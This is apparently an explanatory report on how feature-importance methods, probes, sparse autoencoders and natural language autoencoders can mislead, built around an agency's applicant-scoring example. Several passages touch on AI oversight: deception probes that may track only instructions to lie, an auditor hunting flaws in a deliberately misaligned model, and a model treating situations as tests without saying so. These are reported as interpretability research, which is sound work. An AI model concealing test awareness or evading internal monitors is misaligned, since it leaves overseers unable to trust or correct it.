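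People can react to a stand-in without spoiling it. If an applicant learns that missed appointments count against her and starts to attend, the lower number is still accurate. But clerks also learn what counts from the agency's refusal letters. An applicant with three missed appointments and no comment on file scores 1.7 and is refused, while one with two missed appointments scores 1.2 and gets a place. A clerk who knows this can enter "rescheduled" instead of "missed" for someone he likes. Two applicants who stayed away on the same three mornings could then have different counts on file, one 2 and the other 3.

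## How measurement error and correlated inputs distort feature importance

Two applicants who missed the same three mornings can have different absence counts on file because of what a clerk typed. If such differences have nothing to do with the applicants, they act as random noise in the count. The noise makes the count less informative and shifts weight onto other inputs, including ones whose meaning is clear. People can therefore read a model's whole formula correctly and still be wrong about why participants drop out.

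### A noisy measure and an irrelevant neighbour

Suppose that only one thing makes people drop out: their disengagement from the programme, T. The agency can't observe T, but it has two inputs:

- A is the number of missed appointments. It measures T with reliability p, the share of its variation that is not noise.
- B is the applicant's youth (age counted downwards). It correlates with T at r, because younger applicants are more disengaged on average. Among equally disengaged people, age makes no difference to the outcome.

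The outcome Y, say how much of the course a person misses, equals T plus noise. T has a variance of 1, all the noise is independent, and A and B are standardised (rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1). The correlation between A and T is then √p. A and B are related only through T, so their correlation is r√p. The covariance with Y is √p for A and r for B.

The best linear weights, a and b, leave an error that is uncorrelated with both inputs. This gives two equations:

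a + r√p × b = √p

r√p × a + b = r

The first equation gives a = √p(1 − rb). Putting this into the second gives b(1 − pr²) = r(1 − p), so the weights are:

a = √p(1 − r²) / (1 − pr²)

b = r(1 − p) / (1 − pr²)

With r = 0.6, they come to:

| Reliability of the count | Weight on missed appointments | Weight on youth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

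Age adds nothing if the count measures disengagement perfectly, but a noisy count misses part of each person's disengagement, and age gives some information about that part. Age overtakes the count once it correlates more closely with disengagement than the count does, which here means when the reliability falls below 0.36. Swapping √p and r turns one formula into the other, so the data can't show which input measures T and which is only correlated with it.

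Collecting more files would not help, because these are the weights for unlimited data. An accuracy test would favour using age, because at a reliability of 0.3, adding it raises the share of the variation in disengagement that the model captures from 30% to 50%. But two equally disengaged applicants whose ages differ by one standard deviation would get scores 0.47 apart on average. A faithful explanation would attribute this gap to age, and a reader would probably conclude that youth makes people drop out. Age is a well-defined input, and the explanation misleads only because another input is noisy.

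### Leftovers that look like effects

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) calculated how often researchers would mistake such leftover correlations for separate effects. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the correlation (−0.02). But when they adjusted for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a correlation of 0.33 remained. In 10,000 repetitions, ice-cream sales seemed to have a separate effect 92% of the time.

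They also calculated error rates for more ordinary studies. In each case below, a confounder fully explains the link between a predictor and an outcome, and the correlation given is the confounder's correlation with each of them. A sound test would falsely detect a separate effect of the predictor 5% of the time.

| Sample size | Correlation | Error rate at reliability 0.4 | Error rate at reliability 0.8 |
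|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

Larger samples make the problem worse because the leftover association really is in the data, and more data makes it easier to detect. The error rate usually peaks when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7, since very noisy measures hide every relationship.

Noise can also make one construct look like two. Suppose two measures of the same thing each have a reliability of 0.8, and the thing itself correlates with the outcome at 0.5. More than 65% of studies of 300 people would then wrongly find that both measures matter separately. Westfall and Yarkoni found signs of this in real data from 604 people who had filled in two personality questionnaires that both measure extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. Ordinary regression often gave the two versions of a trait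 separate effects on people's behaviour. A structural equation model, which estimates the noise from how well the questions agree, almost never did.

These error rates are calculated for chosen values and don't show how often published studies are wrong. The rate for any particular study depends on how reliable its measures are, which researchers often don't know.

The agency could correct its weights if it knew the reliability. Dividing the count's correlations by √0.3 and solving the equations again gives weights of 1 for disengagement and 0 for age. But if the agency assumed a reliability of 0.5 when it was actually 0.3, it would get weights of 0.63 and 0.31. Westfall and Yarkoni therefore recommend trying a range of reliabilities.

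More flexible models have the same problem. *Latent trait or sum score*, a 2026 article on predicting how patients rate their symptoms after psychological treatment, cites simulations with noisy inputs and outcomes in which random forests did no better than regression. Neither method found the true curved relationship, and increasing the sample from 4,000 to 100,000 people barely improved the predictions.

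### Inputs that help without predicting anything

In the agency's data, age at least goes along with dropping out. An input can also get a large weight when it has no relationship with the outcome at all. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple case from brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Another picks up only the disturbance:

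x1 = s + d, x2 = d, y = s

The best formula is x1 − x2, which recovers y exactly. The weights are 1 and −1, so both channels look equally important, although x2 contains no information about y. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the unrelated channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, and including it raises the correlation with the right answer from 0.83 to 0.92. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

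The agency could have a suppressor too. Suppose its clerks count the agency's own cancellations as missed appointments but also log them in a separate column, and that the cancellations have nothing to do with how applicants behave. The number of appointments a person really skipped is then the recorded count minus the cancellations. One applicant has 3 recorded absences, 2 of them cancellations. The averages are 1 and 0.4. Her contributions are:

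- recorded absences: 3 − 1 = +2.0
- cancellations by the agency: −(2 − 0.4) = −1.6

The applicant skipped one appointment, compared with an average of 0.6, and the model has used the second column to correct an unclear first one. A reader who sees the two contributions separately might think that the agency keeps people in the programme by cancelling their appointments. A single line reading "appointments skipped: 1" would be clearer. A counterfactual explanation would be even more confusing, because adding one to the cancellations column alone would lower her score by 1, while a real extra cancellation would raise both columns and leave the score unchanged.

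In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how popular explanation methods handle a two-input problem of this kind. SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all include the suppressor in their explanations. So do LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, and permutation importance, which shuffles an input and measures the loss of accuracy. A common test of faithfulness, which removes an input and checks whether predictions get worse, also counts the suppressor as important, because removing it does make predictions worse.

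One remedy is to measure how each input varies with the model's output instead of interpreting the weights directly. In the brain example, the output is s, which is unrelated to x2, so x2 gets a score of zero. Some researchers now use this method routinely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for instance, converts its model's weights into these measures before interpreting them.

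But the remedy does not help with the agency's noisy count. At a reliability of 0.3, the model's output has a covariance of 0.55 with missed appointments and 0.60 with youth, so age still ranks as more important. Age is associated with dropping out, and we can't tell from the data alone that it has no effect.

### A standard for correct explanations

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) trace these problems to how researchers develop explanation methods. Researchers usually start with an algorithm and rarely state which question its importance scores answer. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method to solve it, and then check the method by proof and on artificial data where the right answer is known.

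For many purposes, the minimum requirement is that an input gets a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target. This applies even to simple models with formulas as readable as x1 − x2. Haufe and colleagues accept that a model with few inputs leaves fewer to investigate, but its weights still have no single interpretation unless we know how the data arose.

The standard also matters for discrimination. A weight on sex or race may mean that the model favours one group, or that it removes an irrelevant group difference from another input. A hospital model could use skin colour to correct pulse oximeter readings that are too high in patients with darker skin. Deleting skin colour might then make predictions worse for those patients. But an attribution would still list it as a factor in their risk. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025)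 notes that a high attribution value for a trait such as race may raise ethical or legal concerns.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that telling these cases apart takes causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × (grams of carbohydrate) + 40 × (1 if diabetic) + noise

A diabetic who ate nothing and a healthy person who ate 100 grams would both be expected to have a glucose reading of 125. For a given glucose reading, a model that estimates the chance of diabetes must therefore lower its estimate when the patient has eaten more, and ordinary attributions make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes. People reject this interpretation because they know that breakfast raises glucose and doesn't cure diabetes, but the data don't contain that information.

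Relating each input to the outcome separately would give breakfast an importance of zero, but it would miss inputs that matter only in combination. If a corridor lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp, but the two positions together determine whether it is on. Martin and Haufe instead calculate how much an input matters when the other inputs are set by a hypothetical intervention. This method also gives breakfast zero, but it still detects inputs that matter only in combination. It needs a diagram of what causes what, and it assumes that no unrecorded variable influences several recorded ones. The agency's data violate that assumption, because disengagement is unrecorded and causes both missed appointments and dropping out.

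*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that how much suppressors distort explanations in practice is hard to estimate and probably varies between fields. In partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, unrelated channels were unlikely to get high weights in most cases. The examples of suppressors are therefore good evidence that a large weight doesn't prove an association, but they give little indication of how many large weights are misleading.

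### Credit for inputs that move together

To calculate Shapley values, software adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect on the expected output over every possible order. To do this, one must decide what to assume about the inputs not yet added, and researchers disagree about how:

- The marginal version fills them in with values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are.
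- The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known inputs.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that returns x1 and ignores x2, which is an exact copy of x1. Both are 0 or 1 equally often, so the expected output starts at 0.5. In a case where both are 1, the credit is:

| Order of adding | Marginal: x1, x2 | Conditional: x1, x2 |
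|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| x2, then x1 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.5, 0** | **0.25, 0.25** |

The conditional version gives x2 half the credit, because anyone who learns that x2 is 1 can infer that x1 is 1 too. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. They argue that an explanation should report what happens when someone changes the model's inputs, and changing x2 doesn't affect the output. The inventors of SHAP had justified it with the conditional version but used the marginal one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal version the correct one.

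Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). The marginal version runs the model on input combinations that never occur, such as x1 = 0 with x2 = 1, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. The marginal version can also hide discrimination. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal version gave sex no credit. The conditional version explained both networks similarly.

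The conditional version is hard to calculate exactly. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that an exact calculation requires a separate distribution for every subset of the inputs, which means more than a million distributions for 20 inputs.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. They tested this on loans by replacing applicants' features with the average values, starting with the features given the most credit. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal version's ranking, because the conditional version had spread credit to features the model barely used. In another test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response determined by 40 of them.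 For a model that picks only a few inputs from each correlated group, the conditional version found more of the 40. Their division is sensible, though the choice doesn't matter when inputs are independent, because the two versions then agree.

But neither version fixes the problem in the agency's example. Suppose that all the variables are normally distributed and that an applicant is one standard deviation above average in both missed appointments and youth. At a reliability of 0.3, the marginal version credits 0.39 to missed appointments and 0.47 to youth, while the conditional version credits 0.41 and 0.46. Being true to the data doesn't solve the problem because the recorded data don't include disengagement.

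The marginal version may not even describe the model reliably. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models for which SHAP assigns zero importance to the only input relevant to a prediction and nonzero importance to irrelevant ones. Those models are deliberately contrived, whereas noisy records are common.

### What the weights do describe

One can reply that none of the agency's weights is wrong. The formula multiplies youth by 0.47, and an applicant who asks how it reached her score should be told so. The weights also suit their purpose, which is to estimate disengagement. Replacing them with the "true" weights, 1 for disengagement and 0 for age, would raise the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.90, because the formula would put full weight on a noisy count. On this view, the mistake is to read the weights as facts about constructs such as disengagement.

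Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction between auditing a model and using it to learn about the world, and say that current research often conflates the two.

When a model has a single input, noise in that input shrinks its weight in proportion to the input's reliability. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher who uses Portuguese pupils' language grades to predict their maths grades. The weight is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91, and she may conclude that language and maths skills are strongly related. But if the language grade had a reliability of 0.8 as a measure of language skill, the weight for the skill itself would be 0.77 / 0.8 = 0.96. That is outside the interval, which allows for chance in the choice of pupils but not for noise in the grades.

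An applicant who learns that her youth raised her score can still use the explanation to object. But staff who want fewer people to drop out might respond by recruiting older applicants, even though age has no effect on whether people drop out.

Switching to a different model would not help the staff. If the variables are normally distributed, the linear formula is the best possible predictor, so a neural network trained on enough of the same files would learn the same weights. Better records would help, since raising the reliability of the count from 0.3 to 0.75 would cut the weight on youth from 0.47 to 0.21.

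## Whether features found inside neural networks have a more stable meaning

Suppose the agency replaced its two-line formula with a large language model that processed each applicant's whole file. Nobody records disengagement, but the files contain letters, phone notes and caseworkers' comments. The model might combine these into an internal feature that tracks disengagement better than any count of missed appointments. If researchers could find that feature and establish what it stands for, an explanation could name it instead of the messy inputs.

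This could only work where the inputs contain the missing information. Most research on internal features concerns language models, whose inputs contain far more information than a column of counts.

### Training a probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a probe, researchers take texts that someone has labelled, for example as true or false statements, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a formula that gives high scores to texts with one label and low scores to texts with the other. If a layer had only two numbers, the formula might be:

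score = −1 + 1.5 × (first number) − 1 × (second number)

A statement with activations of 2 and 1 scores −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. Logistic regression, a common choice for probes, converts this score to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73% that the statement is true.

Researchers test a probe on texts they did not use to fit it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) held out whole groups of related texts so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. Laubrock also shuffled the labels as a check, and the probes' performance fell to chance.

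*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalogue the information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. It also warns against concluding too much from these results, because a successful probe shows that something in the activations predicts the label, but the model may never use it.

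### Splitting activity into parts and naming them

Researchers can only train a probe for something they already have labels for, but they would also like a list of everything a model represents. They could start with single neurons, the network's basic units, but some neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

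A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two steps. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of parts f, usually much longer and mostly zeros. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from those parts:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

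Training sets the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The function σ removes negative values, and in some versions it keeps only the few largest. Each part has its own direction in W₂, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active parts, each multiplied by how active the part is. Training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more parts become active, and λ sets its importance. A higher λ leaves fewer parts active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

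The parts have no names at this stage, so a person or another language model looks at passages that activate each part and writes a description, such as "percent symbols marking numerical values". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored each description on 100 passages that activated the part and 100 that did not. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the description separates the two sets. The average was 0.72, and only a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8.

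A high score is good evidence of when a part becomes active, but little evidence of what the rest of the model does with it. Many descriptions also fit only roughly. Naming a part this way is like naming a questionnaire scale by reading its questions. The name is plausible, but its construct validity, meaning whether the scale measures what it is named for, has not yet been tested.

### Changing a feature and watching the behaviour

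Internal features have one major advantage over records of missed appointments, because researchers can change them directly and see what happens. If a feature represents truth, strengthening it should make the model more likely to answer "true".

Laubrock tried this with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements as the direction separating them, then shifted the activations along it by two standard deviations at the point where the model forms its answer. In two models trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the shift changed answers as the direction's name implies. It multiplied the odds by about 2.9 in OLMo 2 and 1.4 in Apertus, more than shifts in control directions did.

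In the earlier base versions of both models, the effect was no clearer than that of the control directions, even though probes could separate true statements from false ones perfectly. Laubrock also treats the successful result as a consistency check rather than independent proof, because when a model is about to answer, the direction that separates true from false statements may be the one that separates the answers "True" and "False".

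Natural language autoencoders allow a different kind of intervention. Anthropic developed them partly because the outputs of older tools, such as sparse autoencoders, "don't speak for themselves" (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe activations in ordinary language, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

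This lets researchers edit the description and feed the result back into the model. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 chooses the rhyme for a couplet before it writes the second line. When researchers edited the planned rhyme in the description, the model's rhyme changed, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. The site also quotes Anthropic's figures for a test in which an AI auditor had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of trials with the descriptions, compared with fewer than 3% without them.

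These gains are hard to explain if the descriptions are uninformative, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of trials. Some internal features also have no effect on behaviour when researchers change them. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) proposes using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will affect behaviour.

### Different features from the same network

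If a network had one true set of features, two sparse autoencoders trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting values differed.

An algorithm then paired the parts of the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two parts' directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a part as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this standard, the autoencoders shared only 42% of their parts. For autoencoders with about 131,000 parts trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.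 Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the parts in a typical one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched parts had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865. The algorithm paired it with a part that was active on short strings of characters inside longer words, at a similarity of only 0.10. On average, though, parts that appeared in more of the autoencoders were easier to describe.

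The overlap also depends on how researchers build and train the autoencoder. It rose with longer training and fell as the number of parts grew. An older design had more overlap, and earlier studies that used it with fewer parts reported overlap above 90%.

This instability differs from the kind that affects missed appointments. Once training ends, a part responds to the same passage in the same way every time, whoever runs the software, but the list of parts varies from one training run to another. Counties and postcode areas also divide the same country differently, and neither division is wrong. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features similarly, as a useful way of dividing the activity and not as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

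That may be good enough for exploring a model, but it's awkward for explaining a decision. If the agency's refusal letter listed the autoencoder's most active features as reasons, retraining the autoencoder from a new starting point could change those reasons even if the applicant's file and the model stayed the same.

The number of parts in the autoencoder also matters. Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 parts, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They added parts from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one rebuilt the activations more accurately. Some parts improved accuracy, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others reduced it because they duplicated information the smaller autoencoder already had.

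Larger autoencoders find more features, but they also merge features that a network may keep separate. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six parts needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to describe a blue square. One with nine parts can use a single part for each combination. If training adds a penalty of λ for every active part, the total penalty is 2λ with six parts and λ with nine, even when both reconstruct the network's activity equally well. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the network has only six features.

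Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers in real models by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's parts. A part for "Einstein" was split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The two descriptions are compatible but suggest different tests. Seeing these components might lead someone to expect the model to react similarly to another famous German scientist, which the label "Einstein" alone would not. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the number of parts to suit the task, and they are unsure whether a single correct set exists.

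A feature with a plausible label may have nothing to do with what a network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper compares this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses that did not correct for the huge number of comparisons found areas of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

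In a 2025 study, Thomas Heap and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to untrained language models. In many cases, automated scores for the descriptions of the features were similar to those for trained models. One likely reason is that different words produce different activations even in a random network, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word. Its description is then correct about the text but doesn't reflect anything the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of fault in some saliency maps.

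Later work has not solved the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Some researchers now doubt that the autoencoder is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the neurons themselves are mostly understandable. Almost none of the last layer's neurons made sense in the image model that had convinced many researchers otherwise, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

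Goodfire has also studied language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. If it holds up, explanations could refer to units that don't change when an autoencoder is retrained. People would still have to name those units from examples, and the neurons might have different roles if the model itself were retrained.

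### What a probe takes from its labels

Suppose the agency's caseworkers marked old files as "engaged" or "disengaged" and researchers trained a probe on those labels. The probe would pick up whatever distinguished the two groups. If caseworkers tended to mark people who wrote short, clumsy letters as disengaged, the probe might partly track writing skill, but the researchers would still call what it measured "disengagement" because the caseworkers had used that label.

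A probe for deception has the same difficulty. If the examples of deception all come from prompts that tell a model to lie, the probe may detect the instruction to lie. It could then do very well on similar examples but miss a model that deceives without being told to.

Laubrock's study includes a clear test of this problem for truth. The training statements were simple ones about cities and countries, and the test statements contained a "not":

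| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Bokaro is in India | Yes | Yes |
| Bokaro is in China | No | No |
| Bokaro is not in China | Yes | No |
| Bokaro is not in India | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, a statement is true exactly when its city and country match, so the labels fit either property. A negated statement is true when they don't match.

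Laubrock measures performance with d′, a statistic from the psychology of perception:

d′ = √2 × z(p)

Here p is the share of pairs, each with one true and one false statement, in which the true statement gets the higher score, and z converts p into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives p = 50% and d′ = 0. A negative d′ means that the false statement usually gets the higher score.

On the negated statements, the probe for the OLMo 2 base model ranked only 18% of pairs correctly (d′ = −1.28), and the probe for Apertus ranked 16% correctly. The "truth" probes had apparently learned to detect whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Laubrock then used the same simple statements, labels and procedure to train probes on the models after supervised fine-tuning. These probes ranked 69% of the negated pairs correctly in OLMo 2 and 98% in Apertus, so they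 tracked something different from the base-model probes.

Probes for authorship failed in a similar way. Laubrock trained them to distinguish human-written from AI-written newspaper text, then applied them to German chat messages. In the Gemma models, the typical probe ranked about 37% of pairs correctly. Probes trained on chats did better on news, typically ranking 60% to 73% of pairs correctly.

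Simple classifiers that counted words and did not use a network's activations also got AI and human chats backwards after learning from news. The signs of AI authorship differ between the two kinds of text. Measurement invariance rules out this same fault in a psychological test. Looking inside the network did not fix the problem because the shift in meaning was already present in the inputs.

### What models represent and what their answers use

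Laubrock's paper is mainly about the gap between what a probe can read in a model and what the model's answers depend on. It uses the psychologist Egon Brunswik's distinction between how informative a cue is and how a person uses it. For example, a juror may take a witness's hesitation as a sign of honesty when it is a sign of lying. Psychologists have to infer how people use cues from the judgements people make, but they can compare a language model's answers with its internal activity.

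Laubrock gave six base models and their post-trained versions a total of 641 German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. (Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.) Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred the answer "AI" to "human". This separates a poor ability to distinguish the texts from a bias towards one answer, because such a bias raises or lowers the preference for every text but cannot reverse the order in which the preference ranks them.

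The typical probe ranked 83% of pairs correctly for chat messages, 97% for newspaper text and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance and sometimes far below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B ranked only 24% of newspaper pairs correctly. Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, enough to reduce a judge's accuracy from 50% to about 41%. On the chats, most post-trained models treated long words and many nouns as signs of AI, although neither was a sign of AI in that collection.

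Counting words worked at least as well as the probes, so a probe's success may reflect ordinary differences in vocabulary that survive in the activations rather than a concept of authorship. The probe results therefore don't establish that these models internally identify who wrote a text but leave it out of their output.

The negated statements are stronger evidence, because it is hard to tell from word counts whether Bokaro is in China. Probes trained on those statements ranked them perfectly in all six base models. But the OLMo 2 base model answered only 71% of pairs correctly, and the Apertus base model 27%. After supervised fine-tuning, both rose above 99%.

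To find out where the improvement came from, Laubrock copied activations from the fine-tuned version of each model into the base version while it ran. Halfway through Apertus's layers, copying only the activations for the words after the statement raised the base model's answers to the maximum, while copying those for the statement itself had no effect. Training had therefore mostly changed how Apertus used the statement. In OLMo 2, copying the statement's activations at a slightly earlier layer transferred 82% of the improvement, so training had also changed how that model encoded the statement.

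A final experiment tested whether labels could set the direction of an answer. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 on the same 20,000 conversations, adding about 2,000 news articles labelled as human or AI-written. Some copies got correct labels and others random ones:

| Texts to judge | Pairs ranked correctly after random labels | After correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| More news from the same sources | 54% | over 99% |
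| Local newspaper | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 51% | 84% |
| Chat messages | 44% | 34% |

Training on correct labels for news made the answers about chats worse than guessing, although a new probe could still rank about 82% of the chat pairs correctly. The answers about individual chats correlated with the scores of a news probe fitted to the original base model (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.04 after training on random labels). Training had apparently connected the answers to an internal feature that was a good sign of AI authorship in news but misleading in chats.

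The experiment shows that labels can do this, but it did not reproduce the models' official post-training, so it does not show that labels caused the decline that followed. The models were also small by current standards. Still, the result raises a problem for explanations that neither a clear feature name nor an accurate probe can solve. An auditor might find an "AI-written" feature inside a model and cite it as the reason for a verdict that depended on something else. Or the verdict might depend on that feature in a setting where its meaning no longer matches its name.

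### What the developers now expect from these tools

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

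The shift is happening partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes internal monitoring more urgent, and partly because there is a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens. Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

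Internal features can still be useful despite the change. During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated the findings with other methods. A monitor can be valuable even if many of its alarms are false, because people can investigate each one, whereas an applicant who receives a wrong reason for her refusal has no similar way to check it.

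Translating activations into ordinary sentences means that nobody has to choose a label for each feature. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful. It rewards them for helping the second copy rebuild the activations. In principle, the two copies could use "suspicious" for a pattern that has nothing to do with suspicion, and the second copy could rebuild the activations just as well. Both copies start as ordinary language models, which probably keeps most words close to their usual meanings, and the descriptions became more informative over training. Neither fact guarantees that a particular word means what a reader would take it to mean.

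### What the agency would gain

Looking inside the model mostly moves the problem of unstable meaning from the inputs to the features. A feature's name would depend on the labels used to train a probe, or on the passages someone read before naming it, much as an input's name depends on a clerk's routine for recording it.

A model that processed the words of Rotterdam's comments could have responded differently to praise and criticism, which would have been an improvement. But the improvement would have come from the richer inputs, not from looking inside the model.

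The other gain is that researchers can experiment on a model far more freely than on past applicants. Suppose they found a feature in the agency's model they wanted to call "disengagement". They could take files where the applicant had attended everything, add two cancellations by the agency, and see whether the feature became more active. If it did, the feature would be tracking gaps in the calendar rather than disengagement. They could then reduce the feature's activity and check whether the model still refused the applicant.

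Such tests need files in which someone has established who cancelled what. If an applicant's file doesn't record this, the feature's value would at best be a guess based on people with similar files.

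## What an interpretability claim must state and test

Suppose researchers studied the agency's language model and reported that one internal feature "represents disengagement", and that the model refused an applicant "because of" it. The first claim is about what a pattern of activity means and the second is about what caused a decision, so they need different evidence. Several works from 2026 propose rules for such claims. Most of the rules concern causes, and they help with meaning mainly by requiring researchers to state their assumptions about what a feature means.

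### Validation is not identification

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain networks by studying their internal workings, and they often use causal language. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that they should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. Economists who claim that a training scheme raised wages have to state the assumptions that rule out other explanations, for example that the people who joined were not already more employable. An effect is identified if the data and these assumptions together leave only one answer. Interpretability researchers more often report a validation metric, such as how much the output changed when they altered part of the network, which doesn't by itself rule out mechanisms other than the one they propose.

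A numerical example by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, shows the difference. Applied to the agency, it has three numbers inside the model for each file:

- The first rises with missed appointments, but the rest of the model ignores it.
- The second could change the score, but it is 0 for every real file.
- The third rises with clumsy writing, and it drives the score.

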